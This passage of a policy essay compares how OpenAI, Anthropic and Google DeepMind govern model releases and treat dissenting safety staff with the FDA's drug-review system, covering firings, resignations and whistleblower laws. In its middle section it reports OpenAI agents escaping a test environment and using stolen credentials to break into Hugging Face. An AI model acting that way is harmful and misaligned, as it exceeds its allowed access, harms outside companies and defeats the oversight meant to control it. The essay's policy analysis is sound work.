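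The safety staff work under research executives. OpenAI's head of safety and head of ethics left in the same week in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The new head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports to a vice president responsible for both research and safety, WIRED reported. In a memo announcing the change, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them on much shorter cycles.

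That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Jain. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement.

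Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, and informed the board. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He had the seniority to block a release, but he also helped direct the research that produced the models.

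In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones take the lead, and it promised regular public reports on risk. The FDA's new-drug office could not have rewritten its approval standard in this way, because Congress had put that standard into law.

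Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company cannot release the model generally until a suitable governance body accepts that argument. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including a council on advanced AI led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. These councils can decide as well as advise, but their members are executives of the company that wants to sell the model.

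### Publishing and objecting

None of the three frameworks gives staff a right comparable to that of FDA scientists, who can submit a paper if managers are slow to clear it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because he found the company's limits on publishing too tight, although he thought it reasonable for a company to have some. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of papers and could delay strategically important work on generative AI for six months.

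A dispute at Google in late 2020 closely resembles the one over Graham's poster. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for agreeing, and Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, a few months later, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

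Objections inside a developer are also harder for outsiders to see than those in the FDA's approval files. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's recommendations, and employees can ask for a summary. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic invited comments from internal teams and let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the public mostly sees system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and a company has no duty to include its scientists' objections in them. Nobody could count disagreements about AI models the way MacGregor and her colleagues counted those in the FDA's files.

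| Question | FDA drug center | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The new-drug office, or officials above it | The chief executive or his delegate; a board committee can halt it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| Does the safety group decide? | No, but it can appeal to the center's director | No, it recommends | One safety official shares the decision | Councils of executives decide |
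| Can staff publish without clearance? | Yes, after 30 days, with a disclaimer | No stated right | No stated right | No stated right |
| Does the public see objections? | Often, if the FDA approves the drug | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |

A written framework may matter little if managers can set a warning aside before it reaches the people the framework names. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

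That account comes from *The New York Times*, which twenty House Democrats cited in a letter to OpenAI that October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. If the account is right, the employees could warn but had no power to delay the tests, which put them in much the same position as the FDA safety staff who described their consults as falling into a black hole.

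### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

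On October 1, OpenAI said three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company answered the next day. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

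Each of the three described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

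Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also deny leaking information about a new kind of model to the press.

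OpenAI has not published its evidence against the safety researchers it fired. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, a safety group that investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspicion that the researchers had passed on model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

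Disappearing messages are consistent with either account. Someone could use them to hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit, and once they are gone neither side can easily prove what they contained. OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The dispute may depend largely on whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and kept his managers informed. He and OpenAI could therefore agree that he shared documents but disagree about whether he had removed enough sensitive detail. Graham's managers had also relied on conflicting clearance rules.

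The timing made the dismissals look worse. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. About two weeks later, the company's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI was policing its safety staff instead of its own conduct. All three writers support AI whistleblowers or have worked inside a developer, and they had no more access to OpenAI's evidence than other outsiders.

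Their criticism of voluntary oversight does not depend on who was right about the firings. A company that chooses what an evaluator may see and which employees may talk to the evaluator can narrow the investigation at any time. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

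The researchers also say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but at least some people at OpenAI probably became more careful after a guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. Graham and Mosholder, by contrast, kept their jobs.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. No answer appears to be public.

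### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

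According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The Senate would have been very surprised if an FDA manager had said the same about Graham in November 2004. However, Hubinger was speaking about dangers from future systems, and his agreement commits Anthropic to much less than acting on the warning would.

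Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular danger. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would come under pressure to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before he would have received his shares. This makes a financial motive for the warning less likely, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Shares also create a pressure that Graham did not face, because a government salary does not rise with sales of the product under review.

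David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's job gave him a close view of how the company described its risks to the public, but outsiders cannot easily check his judgment of its culture.

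### What the law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover AI developers' staff, and most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless a specific law or contract forbids it. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. Many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

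California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows that gap. It covers developers of the largest models and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law that protects FDA reviewers sets no minimum number of victims.

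Under SB 53, an employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list doesn't include reporters or outside evaluators. Korbak's conversations with METR and Coxon's posts on X would therefore probably not count as protected disclosures, even if Korbak's account of the firing is entirely right. The two employees who warned executives about monitoring chose a listed recipient, but they would still have to connect the missing monitoring to a catastrophe.

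Once an employee of an AI developer shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to meet the same standard of proof as the FDA. Unlike an FDA employee, she can go to court without first going through the Office of Special Counsel.

SB 53 also makes warnings harder to ignore. Large developers must offer an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter. FDA safety staff in 2004 had no right to a reply. Because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, an employee who sees managers skip a promised test can report a violation of law. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

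New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act mainly helps employees by creating more duties whose violation they can report, because New York's general labor law already protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about a violation of law or a substantial danger to the public.

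Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will give worried employees someone to talk to who is there because the law requires it, not only because the company invited them. How much that helps will depend on whether auditors can interview staff without their managers present.

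In May 2025 Grassley, who had defended Graham and Mosholder two decades earlier, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties. The bill would protect contractors and current and former employees who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the conduct was legal. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days, and recover double back pay. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights.

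The bill would protect disclosures to Congress and regulators but, like SB 53, not disclosures to journalists or groups such as METR. It does not appear to have become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### An approval agency for AI

Several writers have proposed regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares the most capable general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. They wanted regulators to have access from early in development, and developers to have to prove that a model is safe. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also stresses the leverage regulators gain from keeping a product off the market.

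If a government agency had the power to approve AI systems, the safety staff at OpenAI could send it their evidence, and an official outside the company would have to sign the decision. That would remove the largest difference between their position and Graham's. But Graham complained about an agency that already had the power to approve drugs, so creating one for AI would only move part of the dispute into the government.

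In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval would transfer easily to AI. They point out that a regulator would struggle to define the product. A pill stays the same compound after approval, while developers and customers can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or build it into other software. Drug trials measure harms that reviewers can list in advance, but nobody knows the full range of harms an advanced model might cause, let alone their probabilities. The risks can also spread to people who never used the product. Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

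The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. The FDA can block a drug trial before it starts. An AI regulator would need similar power over a company's internal tests, which would be more intrusive and would require the regulator to act much faster than the FDA did over Vioxx.

Other writers focus on the company itself, where the comparison is closer. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that reports to the board instead of management. The team would check whether the company's risk procedures work, give directors a second source of information and receive complaints from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, such a team could have told the Safety and Security Committee about the monitoring problem without asking the executives who wanted to ship.

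Internal auditors depend on the company they audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, sets out a method for auditing AI systems before release and acknowledges that internal auditors share the interests of the organization they examine. Gebru and Mitchell, two of the paper's co-authors, had both left Google within about a year. Auditors may also confirm that a company followed its procedure without judging whether it reached the right conclusion, as the FDA's dispute board had to do with eteplirsen.

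In some ways AI safety staff are better placed than the FDA's drug-safety staff were. They work on a model before its release, whereas the FDA's drug-safety office had little role before a drug was approved. If a developer accepts that a model on its own servers is dangerous, it can switch the model off the same day, far faster than the FDA could change the Vioxx label. The developer loses that advantage if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

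Safety teams inside AI developers have less outside help than FDA dissenters did. Graham had an ally who chaired a Senate committee, and GAO could search the FDA's files. AI insiders can get lawmakers' attention too. Coxon's warning alarmed members of Congress (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), and he later testified to the New York City Council (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). But the representatives who wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena on their own. They also did not oversee the company's budget, so OpenAI had less to lose than the FDA did by giving lawmakers a poor answer.
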